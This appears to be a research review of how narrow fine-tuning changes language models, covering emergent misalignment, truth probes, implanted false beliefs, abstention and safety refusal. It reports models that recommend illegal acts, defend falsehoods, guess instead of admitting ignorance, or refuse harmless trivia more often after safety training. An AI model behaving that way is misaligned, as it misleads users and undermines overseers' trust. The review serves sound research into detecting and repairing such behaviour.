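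The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including some who give bad advice, and that fine-tuning can make wrong answers more likely by strengthening the model's tendency to imitate these speakers, including their other habits.

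Finding these features with a frozen dictionary is weak evidence that fine-tuning created no new ones. The steering results are better evidence, because adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Galichin and colleagues cite these findings as support for feature drift.

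Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more often factually wrong, so the feature is not a truth signal. Steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Harmful recommendations and false statements can evidently have different internal causes, even though training on wrong advice increases both.

### How much correct data reverses the effect

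Wang and colleagues quickly reversed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. After 35 training steps with four samples each, training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. They did not run this repair on one of the models trained on wrong advice.

Epifano repaired the medical model whose rate was 28.5 percent by training it for a further 107 steps on 1,712 corrected answers, which lowered the rate to 2.4 percent. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5 percent, but training on the same number of general chat replies lowered it only to 14.9 percent. The repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the original, scoring 10 to 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

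Correcting bad answers also worked better than deleting them when Epifano edited the data before training. Replacing a quarter of them with correct ones cut the rate to 19.5 percent, while deleting the same quarter left it at 26.8 percent, which was not clearly different from leaving the data unchanged.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes how meaningful such fast recoveries are. In its experiments, models seemed to realign almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the lengths were equal, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This objection applies less to Epifano, who asked for corrections close in length to the original answers and chose chat replies of similar length for comparison. But Epifano did not test whether the bad behaviour would return on prompts that resemble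 the poisoned data.

The same experiment suggests that the models trained on the full set of bad advice kept their medical knowledge. They could still pick the right treatment from a list while recommending the wrong one in their own words. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, no version that Epifano tested moved more than 0.31 percentage points from the original model's accuracy. But a judge's average score for the quality of written medical answers fell from 93 to between 36 and 40 in the models trained on the full set.

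### Do misaligned models still represent the truth?

Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on three models before and after training the models on bad medical advice. The new probes still separated true from false statements in the misaligned models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on labelled pairs of statements. But their directions differed greatly from those of the old probes, with cosine similarities of 0.35 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.49 in Qwen3-8B and 0.58 in Llama-3.3-70B.

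The paper compares this with a cosine of 0.97 in versions of Llama fine-tuned to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 0.97 was measured at layer 30 and the 0.58 at layer 56. A second comparison in the paper, apparently at layer 56, gives 0.82 for the same kind of training and 0.40 for a more intensive method of character training. The more intensive method rotated the direction further than the bad medical advice did, so a large rotation is not specific to harmful data.

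To see whether particular falsehoods had become more credible to the model, Sturgeon and colleagues put each probe score $s$ on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{false}}$ and $m_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements in the same model, so $z$ is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. The table gives the change in $z$ for false statements after training on bad medical advice.

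| False statements | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for those who committed them | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Plain factual errors | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

In two of the three models, plain factual errors did not move. Claims such as Holocaust denial moved by as much as two fifths of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. With the old probe and scale, the shift for Holocaust denial was larger, about 0.5 in every model. Part of that increase could come from a general shift in the hidden states, which the old scale cannot correct for.

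Many of these statements carry moral judgements, and a probe trained on plain facts may respond to something other than belief in them, such as how likely the model is to endorse the sentence. The readings therefore may not show that the misaligned models came to believe the claims. They also don't match behaviour very well. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a false statement as if the model had just made it, then challenged the model with "Are you sure?" The misaligned Llama model defended such statements 56 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for true ones. It often defended even plain factual errors, whose probe scores had hardly changed. The model had become more willing to defend false statements that its hidden states still represented as false.

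None of the 13 categories of statement covers medical treatment, so the experiment does not show whether the models still marked their own bad advice as false. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it tested the subject of the training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, which a judge had sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the worst.

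When these models answered new questions in their own words, their answers were about as wrong as those in their training data. When they had to choose between answers, their probabilities still favoured the true one. This resembles Epifano's result with MedQA, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues take it as a sign that the models' beliefs survived. But the training data contained only written answers, so both results may show only that the new behaviour did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The truth probe gave a less reassuring result than the probabilities. As the training answers became more wrong, the probe became worse at separating that kind of answer from the truth.

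In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events or other facts on which it had firmly preferred the truth. After training, all the models asserted the false version. The researchers measured each model's surviving belief in the true version, which is the gap between the probe's average scores for the true and false versions, divided by the spread of its scores on unrelated statements. Models with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier.

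The method used to create the data also mattered. Some of the data came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The rest came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. Data from the model with the story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and usually led the probe to favour the false version. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true. Their data fit that idea, but the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. Answers from a model told to deceive may contain traces of deceit that the fine-tuned model picks up, whatever it represents as true.

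These results and those of Sturgeon and colleagues could both be right, because the two studies measured different statements. One study links misalignment to a shifted truth signal, and the other to a truth signal that resists change. A model could still represent a fact it has learned to deny while coming to rate unrelated, inflammatory falsehoods as closer to true. To check this in a medical model, researchers would have to probe both kinds of statement in the same model.

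### When training moves a statement to the other side

A truth probe can also fail because training has changed which statements the model represents as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all presupposed one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts. The claims ranged from obviously false, such as a different law of gravity, to plausible but untrue news events. For most claims, but not the most blatant falsehoods, a truth probe afterwards rated the false claim as true and the correct one as false.

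The models also used the claims in indirectly related tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, for instance, might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The models mostly kept to the claims when a second model argued against them. The direction still separated what the model treated as true from what it treated as false, but the documents had changed which claims were in each group.

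Slocum and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B still represented implanted falsehoods differently from true statements. They trained probes specifically to tell the two apart, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes identified most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because invented documents have stylistic quirks that the probe could be detecting.

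A model may still retain the original fact when its truth-probe reading is reversed. Slocum and colleagues reversed most readings with a persuasive prompt alone, which changes no weights, and models under such a prompt often abandoned the false claim when challenged. A single truth-probe score therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned something false from one that is following its instructions. Direct challenges distinguished the two, but indirect tasks did not, because prompted models used the false claim there too.

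### Correct but narrow training

Correct answers to the same kinds of question are the natural control for all these experiments because they match the wrong answers in subject and format. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on correct advice in any of their eight subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained on true versions of the facts stayed at the normal rate. A developer who trains a model on sound medical or legal answers therefore has little reason to expect emergent misalignment.

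Real datasets contain mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent were wrong, before any misalignment showed up on the test questions. The error rate in most curated medical data should be well below a quarter, but this was one model and one way of generating errors, so the threshold could easily be lower elsewhere. One precaution is to stop training early. In most of the cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this avoided both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, and kept over 90 percent of the performance on the new task.

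The rotation of the truth direction is harder to extrapolate. Sturgeon and colleagues compared training on bad medical advice with character training, but a model trained on good medical advice would have been a more useful comparison here. Without it, the low cosines could come from the falsehoods, the medical subject matter or the fine-tuning recipe. The stable direction that Du and colleagues found does not settle the cause, because broad chat training covers many subjects, unlike narrow training. Anyone who wants to use an old truth probe on a medical model should test it on that model first, since it might need retraining.

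*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used 292 general examples to score attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, by how well they distinguish truthful answers from invented ones in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model. Applying these scores to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images and text, raised its accuracy from 48.8 to 55.0 percent, which suggests that some of the relevant mechanisms survived specialisation. The scores concern whether an answer fits the context supplied with the question, a narrower test than whether a medical claim is true.

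Other evidence comes only from the models' outputs. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on healthcare, legal or financial data, and measured how much probability they gave to the true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemma-2 2B started highest, at 0.53, and fell by about 0.06 after healthcare or financial training, but by less than 0.02 after legal training. Llama 3.2 1B fell slightly after healthcare training and rose slightly after legal or financial training. TinyLlama hardly changed.

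Training on adversarial versions of the data changed these scores by at most 0.01 compared with training on the benign versions. Either the adversarial data did little harm or the test missed it, so the small changes after benign training are only mildly reassuring. The scores also cannot show whether the truth direction moved. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared Llama-3.1-8B models with a medical version called UltraMedical, attributes the medical model's errors to overuse of existing components rather than reorganised knowledge. That would fit a largely intact truth signal.

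The lesson from Slocum and colleagues needs the least adjustment to apply to training on correct material, because their method resembles ordinary specialisation on a large body of consistent documents. A medical model should come to represent current guidelines as true, but the same process will also lead it to represent outdated guidelines as true. If thousands of training documents repeat an old dosage, a truth probe will probably rate it as true, no matter how well the truth direction has survived. Catching that error requires checking the dosage against a source outside the model.

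## Recognising questions the model cannot answer

A truth probe assesses whether a statement is true, but a clinician often needs to know whether a model can answer a question, which the knowledge-boundary signal tracks. Fine-tuning on data in which every question has an answer can make a model almost never decline to answer. Part of the internal signal probably survives, but the best evidence for this comes from questions with false premises, while doctors and lawyers more often need to know whether the model lacks an ordinary fact.

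### Three reasons a model cannot answer

A question about Singapore's largest volcano has a false premise, because Singapore has no volcanoes. A question about which theory explains all of physics has no known answer. A question about the maximum dose of a rarely used drug has an answer in a reference book, but a particular model may never have learned it. The wording often reveals a false premise or an unsolved problem, but the dose question can be worded just like one the model can answer.

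The usual tests include few questions that are unanswerable because facts are missing. According to Li and colleagues, SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from sites such as Quora and concern opinion, philosophy or unsettled science. For Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ), crowdworkers wrote questions about the future, unsolved problems and false assumptions. UnknownBench contains questions with false premises (the FalseQA part) and questions about invented concepts.

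Missing facts are harder to label. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched the pretraining data of Pythia-12B, an open base model, for documents that answer trivia questions. An earlier method had labelled a question unanswerable unless the model answered it correctly every time. The search found answers to 94.7 percent of the questions labelled this way. Pythia may not have retained those answers, but the result shows that the label "unknown" can cover facts absent from the training data, facts the model stored badly and facts it recalls only sometimes.

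A model can also be wrong because it has learned a misleading association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject ("Barack Obama") to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted the error as an association if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers.

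In Llama, detectors separated correct answers from association errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. Association errors made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of those about the least popular. Medical training could therefore make some errors harder to detect by making medical subjects more familiar, though nobody has tested this in a medical model.

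### Why training on answers teaches guessing

During fine-tuning, a model can reduce its loss on a familiar question by recalling the answer. On an unfamiliar question it has nothing to recall, but it can still reduce the loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result a "blind guess":

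$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for each, and $P$ is a single distribution of answers used for all of them. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best $P$ matches the frequencies of the targets. If 30 of 100 unfamiliar questions have the target "I don't know", the best $P$ gives that answer 30 percent of the time. In a medical exam set where every question has an answer, that share is zero, so the best $P$ always gives a plausible medical answer.

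Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model, on multiple-choice questions. When the target answers for unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's answers shifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions, but it still answered familiar ones normally. In a trivia experiment, they gave unfamiliar training questions the target "I don't know", and the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these targets at random, it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. When the model abstains therefore depends on which training questions have the target "I don't know", not only on how many do.

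The same logic applies to training by reward. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model learned to guess, since guessing scored better on average. It learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0, in which case answering scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above 60 percent.

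The models in these experiments must have detected unfamiliarity, because they responded differently to unfamiliar questions. However, their training rewarded them for responding differently. When familiar and unfamiliar questions all have the same kind of target, training does much less to preserve the distinction.

### What unfamiliar facts do to familiar ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) also found that learning new facts could damage a model's knowledge of old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they fine-tuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the original model and called a fact unknown if none was right.

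The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A regression over the course of training gave

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

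where $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact therefore costs slightly more than learning to produce a known one gains. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the original model had known reliably fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after full training.

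Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested that explanation against an alternative, that similar facts interfere with each other. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases.

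They explain the difference by treating the model's memory as a table of links between places and countries. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of each country $y$ for Milan, by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Here $k$ is the internal representation of a place, $u$ is the output direction for a country, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor measures how much the representations of the two places overlap, and it is close to zero if they have little in common. Drug names that share a stem might interfere with one another in this way, but the experiments did not include any.

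Interference explains why a model forgets answers it had, and the blind guess explains how it responds when it never had one. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to previously known questions and did not measure abstention, so their result does not contradict Kang's. It does show that specialisation can remove some facts from a model's knowledge while adding others.

Self-distillation greatly reduced the forgetting. This method penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. On real facts, it cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. LoRA brought little improvement at any rank tested.

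Fine-tuning does not always teach a model the facts it lacks. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80 percent on questions similar to the training data, but 0 percent on newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions depend on the answers it was fine-tuned to give to such questions, changing those answers to "I don't know" should restore abstention. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early version of this method, led models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to refuse unanswerable questions at very high rates, while ordinary fine-tuning left refusal rates low.

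Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on a set of facts, half of which it did not already know. The model then answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right. When they changed the training targets for the unknown facts to "I don't know", it answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Out of 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36, but wrong answers fell from 57 to 22. The new targets also stopped longer training from reducing accuracy on answered questions.

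The method works much less well on association errors. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had got wrong and answer those they had got right. The models refused 82 percent of the time when the errors were only weakly linked to the subject, but only 33 percent when the errors came from strong associations. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses a probe to select training questions that lie far from the boundary between known and unknown. This should give cleaner labels, but it leaves out the borderline questions on which a professional might most need a warning.

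### The case for intact self-knowledge

Shi and colleagues argue that specialised models need much less retraining than this, because fine-tuning damages only the expression of uncertainty. They used four question sets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and two biomedical sets, MedMCQA and BioASQ. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they ran further tests on other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

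The internal evidence comes from the HotpotQA model, where both new and old probes separated the false-premise questions in FalseQA from sound ones. AUROCs were high across the layers after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The return of abstention after 60 gradient steps is weaker evidence, because the data included "I don't know" answers, which could have taught the model to abstain again.

Their repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, puts some of the weights back to their values before fine-tuning. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix. To score it, the method measures how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to its weights, using the average squared gradient:

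$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right)^2\right]$$

It calculates this once on honesty examples and once on examples of the professional task, then combines the two:

$$r = s^{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s^{\text{hon}}}{s^{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5. One that scores 4 for both has a priority of zero, because restoring it could harm the task as much as it helps honesty. The method selects the half of the neurons in each matrix with the highest priority, but restores them only in the 40 percent of matrices where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. In total, it restores 20 percent of the weights.

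The restored neurons then have to work with others that still have their fine-tuned values. A compensation step adjusts the restored weights so that each layer's output on honesty examples stays close to the original model's. For a fine-tuned weight $k$, the adjustment is

$$c_k = \frac{W_k^{\text{tuned}} - W_k^{\text{orig}}}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\, H^{-1}_{:,k}$$

where $H$ describes how the mismatch in outputs grows as the weights change. If two inputs usually rise together, for example, a smaller weight on one can offset a larger weight on the other.

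The repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor and used 256 examples, half for honesty and half for the task. The average F1 score over five honesty tests rose from 52.0 to 72.8 for the HotpotQA model and from 57.2 to 73.0 for the MedMCQA model. Accuracy on the two tasks hardly changed.

### How much of the repair is better judgement

F1 can rise simply because a model declines more questions. If a test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and the model declines a share $f$ of the answerable ones and $r$ of the unanswerable ones, then

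$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

A model that declines every question would score 66.7 percent on four of the five tests and 47 percent on SelfAware, where 31 percent of the questions are unanswerable. Its average would be about 63 percent, higher than that of either fine-tuned model before repair.

Shi and colleagues also report the gap $r - f$, which a model cannot widen by declining everything. Its average rose from 31 to 43 points for the HotpotQA model and from 35 to 46 for the medical one, so the repair did improve discrimination overall. For the four tests with roughly equal numbers of each kind of question, F1 and the gap together give the approximate refusal rates. These are the rates for the medical model, before and after repair:

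| Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 50% → 84% | 22% → 59% |
| Invented concepts | 33% → 74% | 12% → 34% |
| Natural questions with invented concepts | 39% → 72% | 9% → 31% |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 54% → 85% | 6% → 20% |

After repair, the model declined more than half of the sound questions in FalseQA, and the gap narrowed from 28.6 to 25.7 points. In the HotpotQA model, it narrowed from 23.3 to 17.6 points. The probes had detected an intact signal on FalseQA, so the gap there should have widened if the repair had reconnected that signal to the output.

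The repair also depends less on finding special neurons than its name suggests. These are the average F1 scores when Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Neurons restored | Compensation | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | No | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Random | No | 54.2 | 58.7 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| Selected | No | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Selected | Yes | 72.8 | 73.0 |

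With compensation, randomly chosen neurons achieve nearly two thirds of the full gain on both datasets. Compensation uses honesty examples, so this version still receives information about when to abstain. But the result makes it less likely that a small, distinct set of neurons controls whether the model expresses doubt.

Returning a fifth of the weights to their old values could restore the model's self-knowledge as well as its ability to express it, so a successful repair would not show that self-knowledge had been intact either.

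The medical result is also hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MedMCQA was only 10.3 percent, while random guessing among the four options would get 25 percent right. The main text describes the measure only as accuracy on the test set. The model may have had to write its answers without seeing the options. For comparison, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, counted 78 percent of the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to MedMCQA questions as correct. Until the scoring is clear, the stable medical accuracy is weak evidence that the repair preserves useful medical skill.

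### Does the signal survive for missing facts?

A probe for false premises can use knowledge that fine-tuning is unlikely to change, such as the fact that Singapore has no volcanoes. It can also pick up on odd wording, and a classifier given only the words of each FalseQA question would show how much of the AUROC comes from that.

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts, either invented or from recent news, until the models reproduced them almost perfectly. After full fine-tuning, the models never abstained on a set of unverifiable questions. With LoRA, human judges found that the models abstained appropriately in at most 15 percent of answers.

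Before fine-tuning, Llama's last-layer hidden states for familiar facts and invented facts formed separate groups when plotted. After full fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, the states for familiar facts overlapped completely with those for invented facts the model had never seen. Fine-tuning with LoRA also reduced the separation.

This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, but a plot shows only a few of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state. Shen and colleagues chose those dimensions using a separate set of unverifiable questions, not by how well they separated known from unknown facts. A probe trained on labelled examples might still have found the difference. The two studies also used different kinds of question, and one about an unfamiliar invented person is more like one about a missing fact than one with a false premise is. Training new and old probes on Shen and colleagues'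 models would show which explanation is right.

Shen and colleagues also show that developers can prevent most of the loss. Their method freezes a random 80 percent of the weights. It then replaces the names in the training questions with invented ones and penalises the model for responding to the altered questions differently from the original model. With both measures, abstention on the unverifiable questions stayed above 95 percent, and the models still learned the new facts. In Llama trained on one of the invented sets, freezing alone preserved 81 percent and the penalty alone 63 percent.

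### Probing medical models on medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues come closest to testing the signal within a specialty. They trained probes to predict whether a model would get a medical question wrong before it began to answer. They tested three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

With four datasets combined, the medical models' probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81. These figures probably overstate how well the probes detect questions the models cannot answer. BioMistral got 61 percent of MedMCQA questions wrong but under 5 percent of those in another dataset, so a probe could score well by identifying a question's dataset. On MedMCQA alone, the AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.72, compared with 0.86 for the general model.

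It would be easy to conclude that medical training had damaged the signal, but the medical models started from older and weaker general models, and two of them did little better than chance. When a model guesses correctly, no signal about its knowledge can separate that answer from a wrong guess. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. A perfect detector of known answers would rank a share $k/a$ of the right answers above every wrong one and tie on the others, which gives

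$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{a}\right)$$

| Model | Accuracy on MedMCQA | Perfect detector's AUROC | Actual probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 39% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 29% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 29% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The medical models' probes do about as well as this simple calculation allows. Two of them do slightly better, which could be because of partial knowledge or a model's preference for certain answer letters. The low AUROCs are therefore not evidence that medical training damaged the signal. Vankadaru and colleagues did not test the general models from which the medical ones were built, so their results can't establish whether the signal survived.

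They also tried to improve the answers by steering the neurons and directions associated with errors. Steering did not significantly outperform the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though some had too few wrong answers for a reliable test. They steered only one layer at a time, so broader interventions might still work. For now, these signals look more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for correcting them.

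There appears to be no comparable study of a legal model. In either profession, a better test would apply old and new probes to both a specialised model and the general model it came from, using open-ended questions that are hard to answer correctly by guessing.

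## Refusing harmful requests after domain training

A specialised model may decline a question because it lacks the answer, which is abstention, or because the request appears harmful. The two replies often read alike, and the internal signals behind them overlap. Training on harmless material can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but the size of the drop varies greatly. In one study, four of five medical, legal and financial models still refused at least 99 percent of plainly harmful requests. In another, a general model fine-tuned on medical exam questions refused only about two thirds. The refusal direction, which separates requests a model declines from those it answers, also seems less stable than the truth direction.

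### Abstention and safety refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set has a request about something fictional or unverifiable, a similarly worded request that is unsafe or invades someone's privacy, and a harmless, answerable version of each. For example, the first request might ask for a film character's phone number, which doesn't exist, and the second for the number of someone in the user's apartment building, which exists but which a model should not help find. Only 12 of the sets concern expert guidance in medicine, law or finance.

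They compared six models: the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each that they trained further, first to abstain and then to refuse unsafe requests. None was specialised for a profession. They kept only the sets on which all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the other two, so the results cover clear cases.

For each kind of refusal, the direction is the difference in means between the declined prompts and their answerable versions. The two prompts in a pair have nearly the same wording, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of wording. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B).

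Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared by both kinds of refusal, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no information beyond the cosine $c$, because the shared part of two directions of length 1 always has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Even perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71, so 0.92 indicates less overlap than it seems to.

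The overlap could also come partly from the wording of the reply. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, and in the final layer the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" over "sure". A similar doubt applies to truth directions measured just before a model writes TRUE or FALSE. But the two refusal directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, which seems early for the model to be choosing words.

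### Probes that transfer better one way

Son and colleagues then trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Abstention | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety refusal | Safety refusal | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety refusal | Abstention | 0.80–0.86 |
| Abstention | Safety refusal | 0.58–0.63 |

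The same asymmetry appeared in the two newer models, with the two stages of refusal training reversed, and on a second set of prompts. The researchers suggest that safety refusal depends more on the shared part, while abstention depends more on its own features.

A difference in strength could explain some of this. Both kinds of refusal might shift hidden states along exactly the same line, with abstention shifting them further. In a hypothetical example, answered prompts score 0 on average, safety refusals 1.9 and abstentions 3.3, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each probe's threshold is halfway between the two groups it was trained on, which is 0.95 for safety refusal and 1.65 for abstention. The probes are then 83 and 95 percent accurate on their own kind of refusal, much like the real ones. The safety probe is 91 percent accurate on abstention, but the abstention probe is only 77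 percent accurate on safety refusal, because its threshold is too high.

This invented example has no features specific to either kind of refusal, yet it produces about half of the real asymmetry. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so in this example a transferred probe would have the same AUROC as a probe trained on the kind of refusal being tested. Reporting AUROC for the real transferred probes would therefore help decide between the explanations.

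Abstention and safety refusal differ most clearly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues took the part of the final layer's abstention direction that safety refusal doesn't share, and measured how far each kind of refusal shifted hidden states along it. Both shifts were near zero through most of the network, then went in opposite directions near the end. Using a direction from the final layer makes a late difference more likely, but directions from other layers gave similar results.

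Steering gives some evidence that the difference affects a model's replies. In an example from the paper, adding the abstention-specific part to a model's hidden states made the reply cite a lack of information, while adding the safety-specific part made it cite safety. The paper calls this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the decision to decline forms first and later layers supply the reason.

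The difference between the two kinds of refusal is clearer on average than for single prompts. A probe that detected either kind beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, while a probe for telling the two kinds apart beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. A monitor could therefore detect that a model was about to refuse much more easily than it could identify the reason.

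### What the overlap suggests for domain training

Son and colleagues did not test a medical or legal model, so any conclusion about domain training is an inference. If such training weakens the part of the signal that abstention and refusal share, the model will probably abstain less and refuse fewer harmful requests, even if its training data contained nothing harmful. A dataset in which every question has an answer could then affect safety as well as honesty. A repair that restores abstention by strengthening the shared part could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

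The behaviour of the models that Son and colleagues trained gives this some support. While choosing their training method, they made versions of the three instruct models trained only on safety refusal, and tested them on ordinary trivia questions:

| Model | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17% → 32% | 63% → 49% | 20% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% → 40% | 45% → 39% | 30% → 21% |
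| Gemma-2-9B | 12% → 42% | 68% → 45% | 20% → 13% |

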